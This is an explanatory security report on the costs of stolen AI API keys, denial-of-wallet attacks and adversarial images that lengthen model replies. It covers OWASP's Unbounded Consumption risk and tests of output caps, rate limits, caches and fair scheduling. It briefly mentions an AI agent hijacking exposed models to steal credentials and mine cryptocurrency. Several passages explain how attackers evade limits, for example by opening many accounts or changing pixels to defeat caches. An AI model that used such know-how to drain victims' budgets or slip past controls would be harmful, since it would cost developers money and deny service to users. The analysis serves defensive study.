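| METR | About $600,000 at commercial value | Agent on an exposed server revealed the key | 3 weeks | About $1,200 | The model developer, which had granted free credits |
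| Team in Mexico | $82,314 | Compromised key | 48 hours | About $1,700 | Billed to the team, which said Google offered no reduction |
| TokenLedger's founder | $48,000 | Key in a public repository | About 48 hours | About $1,000 | $25,000 in startup credits on the account, the rest owed |
| Web application's developer | About $2,200 | Key in publicly readable code | Not stated | Not known | Billed to the developer, who requested a refund |

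METR's thief spent at roughly the same rate as the thieves who stole from the two small businesses. METR's total was larger mainly because the theft lasted ten times as long. The attacker who supplied Jet Night spent around 100 times faster, so even a response the next morning would have come too late.

Unit 42 writes that victims have "very little recourse to recover funds" and that the cost could bankrupt a small business. The Mexican case fits this description. But public complaints are weak evidence of how often providers give refunds, because people tend to post while a dispute is still open, and customers who get their money back quickly have less reason to post.

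A provider has some reason to refuse a refund, because it has already done the computing and may not be able to tell whether a stranger stole the key or the customer shared it. But cancelling an $82,000 charge costs the provider only what it spent on the computing, so it might be able to afford a partial refund even when it was not at fault.

### Public chatbots as free models

An attacker can also get free computing without a key. A shop's support chatbot may run on the same kind of model as a coding assistant, and a visitor may be able to get it to write programs. Google places this misuse at the low end of a spectrum, with LLMjacking at the other end, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).

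A single user would probably add little to the shop's bill. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, a 2,000-token answer costs 4 cents in output, so 100 such answers a day would add about $120 a month. A thousand people doing the same would add $120,000 a month, but most of them would find a support chatbot awkward for programming, and a captioning service that accepts only photos would be even less useful to them.

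The risk is higher if someone automates the requests or resells access. Techzine describes a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The attackers looked for AI services open to anyone on the internet, including public chatbots with no login or request limit. Pillar Security, which discovered the campaign, found a marketplace that resold access at discounts of 40% to 60%. Its operators usually tested a service within two to eight hours of a public scan.

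Decoys have no real customers and no bill to run up, so those 35,000 sessions measure attackers' interest in open services, but they don't measure the resulting losses. An open application can lead to something worse than free answers. In the METR theft, the agents on the server had access to the key itself, and the attacker no longer needed the application after obtaining it.

An application can overspend without an attacker, as apparently happened to the developer with the unrecorded GPT-5.2 tokens. Faulty software left running unattended for a weekend could cost far more than those few dollars. As with a theft, the first evidence would be a bill for more tokens than anyone expected.

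### Theft and denial of wallet

A denial-of-wallet attack is an attempt to harm someone by running up their bill for metered computing. Most LLMjackers seem to want the computing itself, and the victim's bill is a side effect. Google describes their aim as making money from the models. Sysdig found some people who wanted free access for themselves and others who sold it to users in sanctioned countries or users a provider had banned.

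Unit 42 reports that many customers of transfer stations are developers looking for cheap access, and warns that rival states could use these services to help train their own models. Some attackers use the models to commit further crimes. Markovic's October 2026 article *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

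A large bill is a danger to a thief because it may lead the victim to cancel the key. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably for this reason. An attacker who wanted only to run up the bill would not need customers or useful replies, and could repeatedly request the longest reply the model allows.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an attacker in Google's report who created and deleted short-lived accounts while watching the provider's billing page to measure the cost to the victim. This would help someone who wanted to run up the victim's bill, but it would also help a reseller who wanted to know how much use the stolen account had already supplied. The other evidence of resale makes the second explanation more likely.

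The victim owes the same amount in both cases, but the motive affects the attacker's choice of method. Verbose images produce repetition and invented details, which a thief's customers would not pay for, so the images could appeal only to someone who wanted to cause expense or delay.

### The cost of each call

If the 500,000 calls in Google's case produced the whole bill, they cost about

$1,000,000 / 500,000 = $2 each.

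A 512-token reply at $10 per million output tokens costs about half a cent, so a stolen call cost roughly 400 times as much. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, $2 buys 100,000 output tokens or 500,000 input tokens. Google did not name the models. Long inputs, which are common with coding agents, are a plausible explanation for the high cost per call.

The figure of $2 per call may be too high. Markovic presents the calls and the charges as one event, while Sugue mentions them separately. If the thief also used the keys outside those eight hours, the bill covered more calls. Unit 42 writes that transfer stations can generate tens of millions of calls a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees. That suggests a much lower cost of around a cent per call, at which a thief does damage mainly by making many calls.

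Verbose images would struggle to match either kind of theft. If 500,000 captions grew from 80 tokens to 512, the added cost would be

500,000 × 432 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $2,160.

Even if every reply were 65,536 tokens long, the added cost would be about $327,000, a third of the bill in Google's case. To add $1 million with 512-token replies, an attacker would need about 231 million altered photos. At a service that captions a million photos a day, the attacker would have to supply every photo for more than seven months.

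Speed is another obstacle. The attacker in Google's case made at least 17 calls a second. Few upload pages would accept photos from one visitor at that rate, but a key for a large company's account may allow that many calls.

### Incidents involving altered images

Google, Unit 42, METR and the developers who described their own losses all blame stolen or exposed credentials. None of them reports an attack that used a verbose image. This is only weak evidence that no one has used one, because they were describing a different kind of attack, which leaves different traces.

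Key theft can leave signs such as new accounts, requests from unfamiliar addresses, and AI services that the company never switched on. A search for stolen credentials would not detect a verbose image, because the image arrives through the application's ordinary upload page and the application sends it to the model from its own server, with its own key.

A small attack could also go unreported, because a company would not hire an incident-response team over an extra $43 a day, as in the earlier captioning example. Even if the developer noticed an unusual number of long captions, the photos might look normal, and they would have no originals for comparison. The developer could test a suspect photo by compressing it and submitting it several times. Consistently shorter captions would suggest that the photo was altered, but many applications may not keep photos long enough for this test.

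The lack of reports is more informative about large attacks. A captioning service that suddenly owed $100,000 would probably investigate as urgently as the victims of key theft did. Its logs would show at least 150,000 extremely long replies to ordinary uploads, or about 23 million replies of 512 tokens, and either pattern would be hard to miss. However, some companies keep such incidents private. Google also does not say how many cases it examined, so the absence of verbose images cannot be used to estimate how rare they are.

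Attackers' incentives also suggest that attacks that use altered images to run up bills are uncommon. A stolen key offers free computing to anyone who wants it, and an attacker who wants to cause expense can do much more damage with the key than through an upload page. The key gives access to the most expensive models on the account, and its holder can request long replies with a text prompt instead of altering an image.

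## Unbounded consumption as a recognized security risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. Since 2023 it has also published a Top 10 for applications built on large language models. One entry on that list, unbounded consumption, is the risk that an application permits excessive, uncontrolled use of a model. It now covers stolen keys, runaway agents and overlong replies. According to OWASP (2026), hundreds of AI security experts contributed to the latest edition of the list, and people downloaded it more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours.

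### From fourth place to tenth, then sixth

OWASP's 2023 list ranked Model Denial of Service fourth. The entry covered attackers who make a model do unusually heavy work, and it already mentioned high costs alongside poor service. In the 2025 edition, Unbounded Consumption replaced it and ranked tenth, according to Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications. OWASP said it made the change to widen the entry to cover resource management and unexpected costs. The new entry also covers model theft, which had been a separate entry, as the security company SecureLayer7 notes in *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions*.

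The entry therefore grew in scope while falling six places. Neither ranking was based on measured harm, because OWASP relied entirely on practitioners' judgment until 2026. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out.

Unbounded Consumption rose to sixth place in OWASP's LLM Top 10 in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to a change of emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry, where attackers can, in OWASP's words, trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* instead attributes it to the resources and costs required to tackle the problem. Invicti's explanation is probably closer to what OWASP meant, because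 it quotes the 2026 document directly on this point.

The climb of four places was the largest on the list, as the security company Citadelo points out in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Excessive Agency, the risk that an AI system has more tools or permissions than its job needs, rose only three places, although Invicti calls its climb the largest. Eric (2026) reports in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that on 12 August the main page for the list on OWASP's website still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

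### What the entry covers

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* gives seven examples of the weakness and six attack scenarios. Grouped by the harm they cause, they are:

| Harm | Examples | Attack scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or unavailable service | Floods of inputs of varying length; repeated inputs too long for the model; unusually demanding queries | One very large input; a high volume of requests; queries that trigger the most expensive processing |
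| Financial loss | Denial of wallet through a high volume of operations | Excessive use of a pay-per-use service |
| Model copying | Extracting part of a model through its API; training another model on its outputs; side-channel attacks | Training an equivalent model on outputs; evading input filters to mount a side-channel attack |

A side-channel attack infers secrets from indirect evidence, such as how a system responds to certain inputs. Here the secrets are the model's weights and architecture.

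OWASP recommends 15 controls. Several limit how much work reaches the model, including checks on input size, quotas on requests per user, timeouts and limits on queued actions. Others help an operator notice unusual use or keep part of the service running under heavy load. About a third are aimed more at protecting the model itself, for example by watermarking its outputs and restricting access to where a company stores its models.

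OWASP's 2025 list of 15 recommendations does not name an output cap or a spending limit, although its general advice to stop any single request from consuming excessive resources could include both. A captioning application that checked the size of every photo and limited each visitor to ten uploads an hour would follow two of the recommendations but could still allow a caption of 65,536 tokens.

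OWASP advises developers not to reveal the detailed probabilities a model assigns to possible tokens. Withholding them would weaken methods such as VLMInferSlow that search for altered images.

The 2026 edition fills much of the gap. Invicti lists token-based cost controls, spending caps and "circuit breakers" that stop an agent when its consumption becomes abnormal. Citadelo adds that these should limit how many times an agent can loop or call itself. The entry still includes request quotas, but OWASP no longer considers them sufficient on their own, because a single request to an agent can set off a chain of further operations.

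### Images and responsibility for the cost

The 2025 entry does not mention images, audio or video. Its scenario about oversized inputs involves an application that processes text, and it describes demanding queries in terms of "complex sequences or intricate language patterns". A verbose image would fit best under demanding queries, but that description gives developers little reason to think of photos. The closest link is OWASP's reference to *Sponge Examples*, an earlier study of inputs that increase a neural network's energy use and response time.

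According to Citadelo, OWASP's 2026 edition lists multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text, among the developments that substantially increase the computation a request needs. It also lists reasoning models and agents. *淺談OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications-Unbounded Consumption* (jj900314, 2026) gives high-resolution images as an example and notes that the new edition lists the abuse of very long inputs as a risk.

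This describes the ordinary cost of large photos and long videos, which is well documented, but it is weaker support for treating altered pixels as a serious threat. Cost asymmetry, the idea behind the entry's new emphasis, also fits stolen keys far better than altered images, because building an altered image can cost the attacker more than the victim loses.

OWASP is unclear about who bears the loss from denial of wallet. In its 2025 entry, OWASP writes that the attack exploits the pay-per-use pricing of cloud AI services and places an unsustainable burden "on the provider." A company that sells a model by the token earns more from heavy use, so "provider" probably means the developer offering the application. The description also fits a company that offers free or flat-rate access to its own model.

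The entry does not divide the controls between these parties either. A developer can check uploads and set quotas for visitors. Another of the 15 controls, training a model to resist hostile queries, falls to whoever trains the model, which a developer who rents access usually cannot do. OWASP places the weakness in an application that allows uncontrolled use, which implicitly gives the developer most of the work. That is reasonable for a guide to application security, but it does not settle who should pay after an attack.

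### How votes and incidents produced the ranking

For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked its vote of practitioners against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Software sorted the 6,639 incidents (86%) that contained enough detail. ReversingLabs reports that the vote carries three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter, because OWASP did not want a single noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

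In simplified form, an entry's result is

0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score.

If both scores ran from 0 to 100, an entry with 50 on each would tie with one that had 60 in the vote and 20 for incidents, and with one that had 40 in the vote and 80 for incidents. Unbounded consumption could therefore have placed sixth with many recorded incidents or relatively few. Neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs gives its vote and incident results separately, though both describe large gaps between the two for other entries.

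The vote kept prompt injection, in which an input makes a model behave in ways the developer did not intend, in first place. On incidents alone, it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP explains that security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the same reasoning could explain almost any low count, and incident data are a weak check on expert opinion if low counts are attributed to good defences.

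The incident record probably also gives too much weight to crashes and too little to bills, because it draws on vulnerability databases. These mostly record software flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The vLLM flaws that let one request crash a server belong there even if no attacker ever used them. A company that receives a huge bill after an employee publishes a key has no software flaw to report, so its loss may never be recorded there. Counting incidents also treats a loss of $2,000 the same as a loss of $1 million.

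Even so, the 2026 ranking has a firmer basis than the 2025 ranking, which rested on judgment alone. OWASP helped produce an article in SC Media, a security publication, that ended its account of the 2025 entry with "The threat is here today". The thefts that Google later documented support that claim for stolen access, but they are not evidence of attacks with altered images.

### Is the category too broad?

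Unbounded consumption covers events that have little in common for the victim. An agent stuck in a loop is an accident, stealing a key is a crime for profit, and a flood of requests may be sabotage. Someone who copies a model may cause no delay and pay for all their usage on time.

OWASP argues in its defence that all these attacks depend on the same kind of weakness, an application that does not limit how much people can use the model. This is convincing for accidents and deliberate overuse. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that an attacker and a looping agent can both exhaust the budget and slow the service for everyone else. A developer can limit the number of steps an agent may take without knowing why it takes them, so a category that depends on intent is of little use for choosing limits in advance.

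The argument is weaker for stolen keys. A thief with the key bypasses the application, so a quota on the application's visitors has no effect. Limits on the account still apply, but the developer also needs to keep keys out of public code and revoke stolen ones quickly, which are access control problems.

Of the risks that OWASP groups under unbounded consumption, model copying fits worst, because it need not involve excessive use. Two works cited in the 2025 entry show this. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a 2023 model that imitated one of OpenAI's, on 52,000 examples that cost less than $500 to generate. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes extracting one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models for under $20. A spending limit tight enough to prevent either project would also stop many ordinary customers. Yet most of the entry's ten references concern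 copied, leaked or stolen models. Only two, *Sponge Examples* and one on an incident at the software company Sourcegraph, clearly concern resource use.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software flaws, already covers a similar problem in an entry called Uncontrolled Resource Consumption. GCVE's *Uncontrolled Resource Consumption* lists 6,067 vulnerabilities under this entry but marks it "Discouraged", which generally means that people classifying a flaw should look for a more specific entry. One known problem is that people use the entry for any flaw that leads to heavy resource use, whatever the cause.

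Eric describes OWASP's diagram of the 2026 risks as having an outer ring of ways into a system, a middle ring of four weaknesses that make an attack worse, and a centre of three final impacts. Unbounded consumption is almost certainly one of the three impacts, since it is neither a way in nor one of the four weaknesses. If so, OWASP itself treats it as a result that many different attacks can produce.

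The objection therefore holds when the category is used to measure threats. If incidents of unbounded consumption doubled next year, the cause might be more stolen keys, more badly written agents or a batch of newly discovered server flaws. The category works well as a reminder to set limits, and it would work better if it left out model copying. Researchers are still sorting out the field, and the stated goal of the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) is to clarify the "problem landscape".

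### How NIST and MITRE divide the same attacks

Two other widely used classifications separate attacks that OWASP combines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by the attacker's objective in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It defines availability attacks as those that deny people timely and reliable access to a system. These include energy-latency attacks, which make a model use more energy or take longer to respond, so verbose images belong in this group. NIST classifies model extraction as a privacy attack. The taxonomy does not cover an agent that loops by accident, because there is no adversary.

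MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS lists separate techniques for denying service, driving up the victim's operating costs (called Cost Harvesting), and extracting a model through its API.

For altered images, the ATLAS division is the most useful of the three because it separates images that delay other users on a busy server from those that only add to a developer's bill. NIST's availability category fits the first case well but the second less well, since everyone still gets timely access. Key theft doesn't fit neatly into ATLAS either, because the thief rarely aims to run up the bill.

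An appendix to OWASP's 2026 edition helps companies move between some of these systems. Invicti reports that it maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks, with fixed version numbers so that the references stay accurate. The nine include ATLAS and two NIST documents on managing AI risk, but not NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy. A security team that wants to use that taxonomy's more precise account of availability attacks has to map it to OWASP's risks itself.

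### What companies do with the list

OWASP's lists matter because security teams use them to decide what to check and because customers and auditors recognize the names, though OWASP cannot enforce its recommendations. The security company CrowdStrike argues that defining these risks helps organizations work out how someone might attack them and choose suitable controls. A developer who wants a spending limit can cite the sixth-ranked risk on a well-known list to persuade a manager before a large bill arrives.

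Security companies also sell services based on the list. Citadelo, for example, offers penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a customer's system) that follow the 2026 edition. Such a test might find that a captioning service has no output cap and report this as unbounded consumption. That would be a fair finding about the service's settings, and the developer should fix it whether or not anyone has an image that could exploit it.

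Showing that a verbose image works on the service would require comparing its replies to original and altered photos, not just finding that a cap is missing. If the altered photos barely lengthened the replies, as was typical of JPPO on Gemini, the missing cap would still be a weakness, but accidents and plain requests for long text would be more likely to cost the developer money.

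## How usage limits shift the loss from one party to another

A captioning service without an output cap can fix that by changing one setting. But every usage limit has side effects, and these often affect someone other than the party the limit protects.

### Output caps

An output cap limits the decoding work for each reply, which protects whoever pays for the tokens and, on a busy server, everyone who shares it. In the greedy-decoding tests by Ni and colleagues, JPPO replies from Qwen2.5-VL took about 46 milliseconds per token, so a reply of 512 tokens takes about 24 seconds and one of 256 about 12. On four cards that are 80% busy, lowering the cap from 512 to 256 tokens would raise the share of JPPO requests needed to overload them from about 4.6% to 8.9%. A cap of 128 would raise it to about 16%, close to the 20% at which extra normal requests would overload the cards.

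The remaining loss falls on users who need long replies. A blind person who asks for a detailed description may need several times as many tokens as someone who wants a caption, and a low cap would cut the description off. Gu and colleagues note that such limits reduce usefulness and fairness. A developer can set a higher cap for descriptions than for captions, but an attacker who can choose the task will choose descriptions.

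Capping the length of each reply also doesn't limit the number of replies. At $10 per million output tokens, a million replies of 1,024 tokens cost $10,240.

### Spending caps and alerts

A hard spending cap limits the total bill. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes one that a developer can set for a project, a part of an account with its own budget. Once the project reaches the limit, further requests fail with an error until someone raises or removes the limit or the next monthly cycle begins. Enforcement is not instantaneous, so the bill can slightly exceed the limit.

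A spend alert sends a notification but does not stop requests, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform*, a guide to managing these settings with configuration software. A developer who has set only an alert keeps paying until someone reads it and acts.

OpenAI's customers have not always been able to rely on a hard spending cap. In *OpenAI*, a May 2024 blog post, Willison welcomed a new project limit above which the company would reject requests, because it made public demos possible "without risk of accidental bankruptcy". *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a later thread on OpenAI's forum, contains customer reports that the feature had disappeared. One customer recalled that it used to stop requests slightly above the limit, and another advised against treating the remaining budget settings as hard caps. These are customers' accounts,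 not a statement by OpenAI, but a developer with an old budget setting should check whether it now stops requests or only sends an email.

A hard cap is very effective at limiting the loss from a stolen key. With a cap of $300, the team in Mexico would have owed about $300 instead of $82,314, and the thief would have reached the cap in about ten minutes. The team's own application would then also have stopped until somebody replaced the key and raised the cap, but most small businesses would gladly accept that outage to avoid the larger bill.

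The exchange is less attractive for a large service under a slower attack. The service that captions a million photos a day normally pays about $102,000 over 30 days. Suppose it sets a cap of $120,000, and an attacker triggers 10,000 replies of 65,536 tokens every day from the start of the month. The bill reaches the cap after 12 days, and about $79,000 of it is for the attacker's replies. Unless the developer raises the cap, nobody gets a caption for the other 18 days.

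A usage cap may therefore help an attacker who wants an outage. *Denial of Wallet* (2021) warns that limits meant to stop a billing attack can themselves cause a denial of service once the application reaches them. The warning concerns serverless computing, where a cloud company runs a customer's code on demand and bills for each use.

A developer can contain the outage by giving the public upload page its own project with a low limit. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, a project limit covers only that project's traffic, while an organization limit covers all projects. An attack on the page would therefore not stop the company's other applications, as long as the organization limit leaves enough room for them.

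### Rate limits and content filters against JPPO

A rate limit restricts how many requests each account may send in a given time. It can keep the service running, but a fixed limit also blocks a genuine surge of visitors. *Denial of Wallet* notes that a limit could adapt to normal traffic, but an attacker could then increase traffic over a long period until the system treated the higher level as normal.

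Ni and colleagues tested a rate limit on the four-card service, using the smallest shares of JPPO traffic that had overloaded it. Each account could send an average of five requests a minute and save up at most two for a burst. Normal users each sent at most one a minute. A single account sent all the JPPO requests, averaging 2.2 to 3.5 a minute depending on the model and photos. This was below the limit, so the service refused only 9% to 17% of that account's requests, all of which came in bursts.

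The table shows normal users' P95 delay as a multiple of their delay without an attack.

| Controls | Qwen2.5-VL, MS-COCO | Qwen2.5-VL, ImageNet | BLIP-2, MS-COCO | BLIP-2, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9× | 47.6× | 108.6× | 94.2× |
| Rate limit | 13.1× | 16.2× | 80.7× | 76.8× |
| Rate limit and content filter | 14.5× | 18.0× | 86.4× | 80.1× |
| Rate limit and early stopping | 12.4× | 15.4× | 72.5× | 66.3× |

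The improvement on Qwen2.5-VL is large for so few refusals. On MS-COCO photos, the rate limit lowered the load from 104% of capacity to 101%. An overloaded queue grows in proportion to the excess load, so this slowed its growth by about three-quarters. But with any of these controls, normal users still waited 12 to 18 times as long as usual on Qwen2.5-VL and 66 to 86 times as long on BLIP-2.

The limit was too loose because it counted requests rather than work. Five JPPO requests to Qwen2.5-VL take about two minutes of card time, so one account could use half the capacity of four cards every minute, although only a fifth was spare. A limit of 1.5 requests a minute would have kept the attacker below the overload point. Normal users would have stayed under it on average, but the service would have refused some of their requests when they came close together.

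The attacker could also have split the 2.2 requests a minute among three accounts. Each would then send 0.73 a minute, less than a normal user sends. Ni and colleagues tested only one attacking account, so their results show how rate limits perform against an attacker who does not try to avoid them.

The content filter was WildGuard, an open model that screens prompts for harmful requests. It rejected 1.2% of the JPPO prompts written for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.3% of those for BLIP-2 and no normal prompts. JPPO prompts contain no harmful requests, so the filter had little to detect. WildGuard also processes only text and would miss an altered photo that arrives with an ordinary prompt. The filter made normal users' requests take 21% to 24% longer while giving those users almost no protection from this attack.

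### Early stopping and repetition penalties

Early stopping ends a reply when it becomes too repetitive. Ni and colleagues' rule tracks how many of the words have appeared before and whether a phrase of up to four words repeats back to back. Across five models, it reduced the length, energy use and time of JPPO replies by only 3.7% on average, with the three measures weighted equally. This is unsurprising, since those replies rarely loop.

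It also reduced the cost of LingoLoop by only 5.7%, although LingoLoop is designed to cause loops. Repeated sentences are usually longer than four words, so the phrase check may have missed them. Compressing, blurring or otherwise cleaning the inputs worked better against LingoLoop, reducing its cost by an average of 17%, but reduced the cost of JPPO by only 5%.

Xing and colleagues had more success against ChronoPatch, which causes a lot of repetition. Their rule stops the reply if more than 30% of the four-token sequences in a 128-token window are repeats. They also tested a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. Each test used 100 altered photos and their originals.

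| Defense | Hostile replies shortened, Qwen3-VL | Hostile replies shortened, InternVL3 | Replies to normal photos changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 27% | 36% | Not reported |
| Repetition penalty | 45% | 66% | 94 of 100 on Qwen3-VL, 51 of 100 on InternVL3 |

If the hostile replies were as long as in the main ChronoPatch tests, the penalty would cut them to about 512 tokens on Qwen3-VL and 345 on InternVL3. They would still be 27% and 41% longer than normal replies, but most of the added cost would be gone.

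Xing and colleagues did not score the quality of the changed replies to normal photos, so these may not have been worse. Their average length fell by 4% on Qwen3-VL and rose by 7% on InternVL3. But the penalty applies to necessary repetition as well as harmful loops. A receipt for four coffees at the same price contains the same words and digits four times, and the penalty makes the model less likely to copy the fourth line correctly. The penalty helps protect the developer from a large bill, but every user may get less accurate text, even when nobody is attacking. Early stopping affects only replies that trigger the rule, so it is probably the better choice for receipts, although a long table could trigger it too.

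### Serving repeated requests from a cache

Storing replies and reusing them for identical requests would weaken an attack that relies on sending one image many times. The cached input that providers sell at a discount is different, because the model still has to generate a new reply each time.

Ni and colleagues estimate how often the service would have to answer repeated inputs from the cache to avoid overload. For Qwen2.5-VL the figure is 35% to 50%, and for BLIP-2 it is 65% to 85%. The necessary rate depends on how much attack traffic arrives. If cached replies take no card time, the overload formula gives

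necessary hit rate = 1 − [(1 − ρ) / (ρ × A)] / [s / (1 − s)],

where ρ is the utilization from normal traffic, A is how many times as long an attack request takes and s is the attack's share of requests. At 80% utilization, a 5% share of JPPO requests on Qwen2.5-VL calls for a hit rate of about 9%, while a 10% share calls for 57%. On BLIP-2, where each attack request does more damage relative to a normal one, a share of only 2% already calls for 74%.

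An attacker can avoid an exact-match cache by changing a pixel or two in each copy, which would probably leave most of the effect intact. The application could treat nearly identical photos as the same, but then honest users might receive the wrong reply, since two receipts from the same shop can differ by one digit. An exact-match cache is a sensible first step because it has few drawbacks for users, but it mainly stops attackers who don't expect it.

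### Fair shares with a Virtual Token Counter

Limits on requests per minute also waste capacity, because they hold back busy customers even when machines are idle. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, replayed ten minutes of traffic based on a public chatbot service, with 27 customers on one accelerator. With a limit of five requests a minute per customer, the server processed 340 tokens a second, compared with 779 without a limit. With a limit of 30, it processed 747, but customers who sent a lot then delayed those who sent little.

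Their alternative, the Virtual Token Counter, decides whose request goes next instead of refusing requests. It works as follows:

1. Each customer has a counter that starts at zero.
2. When the server has room, it admits the oldest waiting request from the customer with the lowest counter. It adds the request's input tokens to that customer's counter.
3. After each decoding step, the server adds 2 to a customer's counter for every output token it has just generated for that customer. Output counts double because it takes more work per token.
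4. When a customer with nothing waiting sends a new request, the server raises that customer's counter to at least the lowest counter among customers who are already waiting.

Suppose a customer and an attacker both send photos of 1,296 tokens, but the customer gets captions of 100 tokens and the attacker gets replies of 1,024 tokens. The server counts each output token twice, so each normal request adds 1,296 + 200 = 1,496 to the customer's counter, and each attack request adds 1,296 + 2,048 = 3,344 to the attacker's. If both always have requests waiting, the server admits about 2.2 normal requests for every attack request, because the attacker's long replies use up the attacker's own share.

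The fourth step stops customers from saving up unused service. Without it, an attacker could leave an account idle for a week and then send a burst that the server would put ahead of everyone else's requests. When Sheng and colleagues tested a version without this step, a customer who had been partly idle later received far more than an equal share.

They also prove a limit on unfairness. If two customers both have requests waiting throughout a period, the service they receive differs by at most

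2 × max(input weight × longest input, output weight × M),

where M is the number of tokens that fit in the running batch. The limit does not grow with time, so an attacker cannot keep pulling further ahead. It can still be large. On a server with room for 170,000 tokens, it comes to 680,000 weighted tokens, or about 455 normal captions. The scheduler can fall this far out of balance because it does not know in advance how long a reply will be and never interrupts one that has started. Sheng and colleagues show that no scheduler that keeps the server busy without interrupting replies can guarantee less than half this difference.

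For the same reason, an attacker who has filled the KV cache, as in the attack by Wang and colleagues, keeps that memory until the replies end. Limiting how much memory each customer may hold would help, but some memory would sit unused when few customers are active.

In an isolation test, one customer sent 30 requests a minute, less than half of what the server could handle, while a second customer steadily increased its rate until it exceeded its share. The first customer's response time hardly changed. The delay fell on the second customer, who had caused it, and this is the best result a limit can achieve.

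However, the counter belongs to the account that sends the requests. Altered photos submitted through the travel application raise the travel company's counter, so its other visitors wait while other companies are protected. To protect its own visitors, the travel company would have to run a similar scheduler before sending requests to the provider. Neither scheduler reduces the bill for requests that it eventually admits.

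### Why many accounts defeat individual limits

A fair scheduler divides capacity equally among accounts, so an attacker can get a larger share by opening more of them. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. With ten honest customers and one attacking account, each is entitled to an eleventh of the server. With 90 attacking accounts, the honest customers are entitled to 1% each, and the attacker can take 90%.

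The numbers can be much smaller on a busy server. In the Qwen2.5-VL test on MS-COCO photos, 42 normal users each sent about one request a minute to cards that could handle 52 a minute in total. With one attacking account, an equal share of card time is enough for 1.2 normal requests a minute, so a fair scheduler could serve every normal user. With eleven attacking accounts, the share drops to 0.98 requests a minute, slightly less than most users need. Each attacking account would need to send only about one JPPO request every five minutes, which no ordinary rate limit would stop.

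Providers can make accounts harder to get, for example by asking for a payment card. They can also use a version of the Virtual Token Counter that gives customers different weights. Lower weights for new accounts would weaken a Sybil attack, but legitimate new customers would wait longer at busy times.

### A global limit in GateDrain

A provider can instead limit the total work it accepts from users who have not logged in, however many there appear to be. *GateDrain* reports a test of this defense on its simulated image classifier, which passes uncertain pictures to a larger model in the cloud. Of the 25 normal users, 12 had logged in and 13 had not. The 25 attackers appeared as 250 separate users, none logged in.

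The defense lets each user send an average of 0.69 pictures a second to the cloud, with bursts of up to five. It reserves half of the queue's 64 places for logged-in users, who always go first. An optional global limit admits 14.95 pictures a second from everyone else combined. When the cloud rejects a picture, the user gets the small model's answer instead.

| Defense | P99 delay, logged-in users | P99 delay, all normal users | Refusals of legitimate users not logged in |
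|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per user | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for logged-in users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per user, reserved places and priority | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| The same, with a global limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The per-user limit had almost no effect when the attackers appeared as 250 users, because each sent only 0.1 pictures a second to the cloud. When they appeared as 25 users sending one picture a second each, the same limit cut the delay for logged-in users to 252 milliseconds.

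In one minute, the per-user limit allows each user 5 + 0.69 × 60, or about 46, pictures. For 250 users, that adds up to 11,600, about five times what the cloud model can process. The global limit allows 917 pictures in total (20 for bursts plus 14.95 × 60), even if the attackers create another thousand identities.

Priority alone protected logged-in users very well but moved the delay to everyone else, tripling the P99 delay for normal users as a whole. Adding the global limit to the other controls cut that delay from 1,600 to 85 milliseconds, but refusals of legitimate users who had not logged in rose from 2.8% to 52.1%. The delay figures cover only requests that the cloud accepted, so they exclude the users it turned away.

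The 13 legitimate users send about 6 pictures a second to the cloud, and the attackers send 25. The limit admits 14.95 of these 31, or 48%, and refuses the rest without distinguishing legitimate pictures from the attackers'. If the attackers sent 50 a second, it would refuse about 73% of everyone's pictures. Delays would remain short, but most people without an account would lose access to the better model.

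Refused users still get an answer from a smaller, less accurate model. *GateDrain* estimates that accuracy across all normal users falls from 89.7% to 85.5%. Nearly all of that loss falls on the roughly half who have not logged in, so their accuracy probably drops by about 8 percentage points. A captioning service with no smaller model would have to refuse the photo.

Loosening the limit reduces refusals but increases delay. At 8 pictures a second, the full defense refused 74% of legitimate pictures from users who had not logged in, and the P99 delay for all normal users was 70 milliseconds. At 32 a second, it refused only 3.1% of those pictures, but the delay returned to 1,549 milliseconds.

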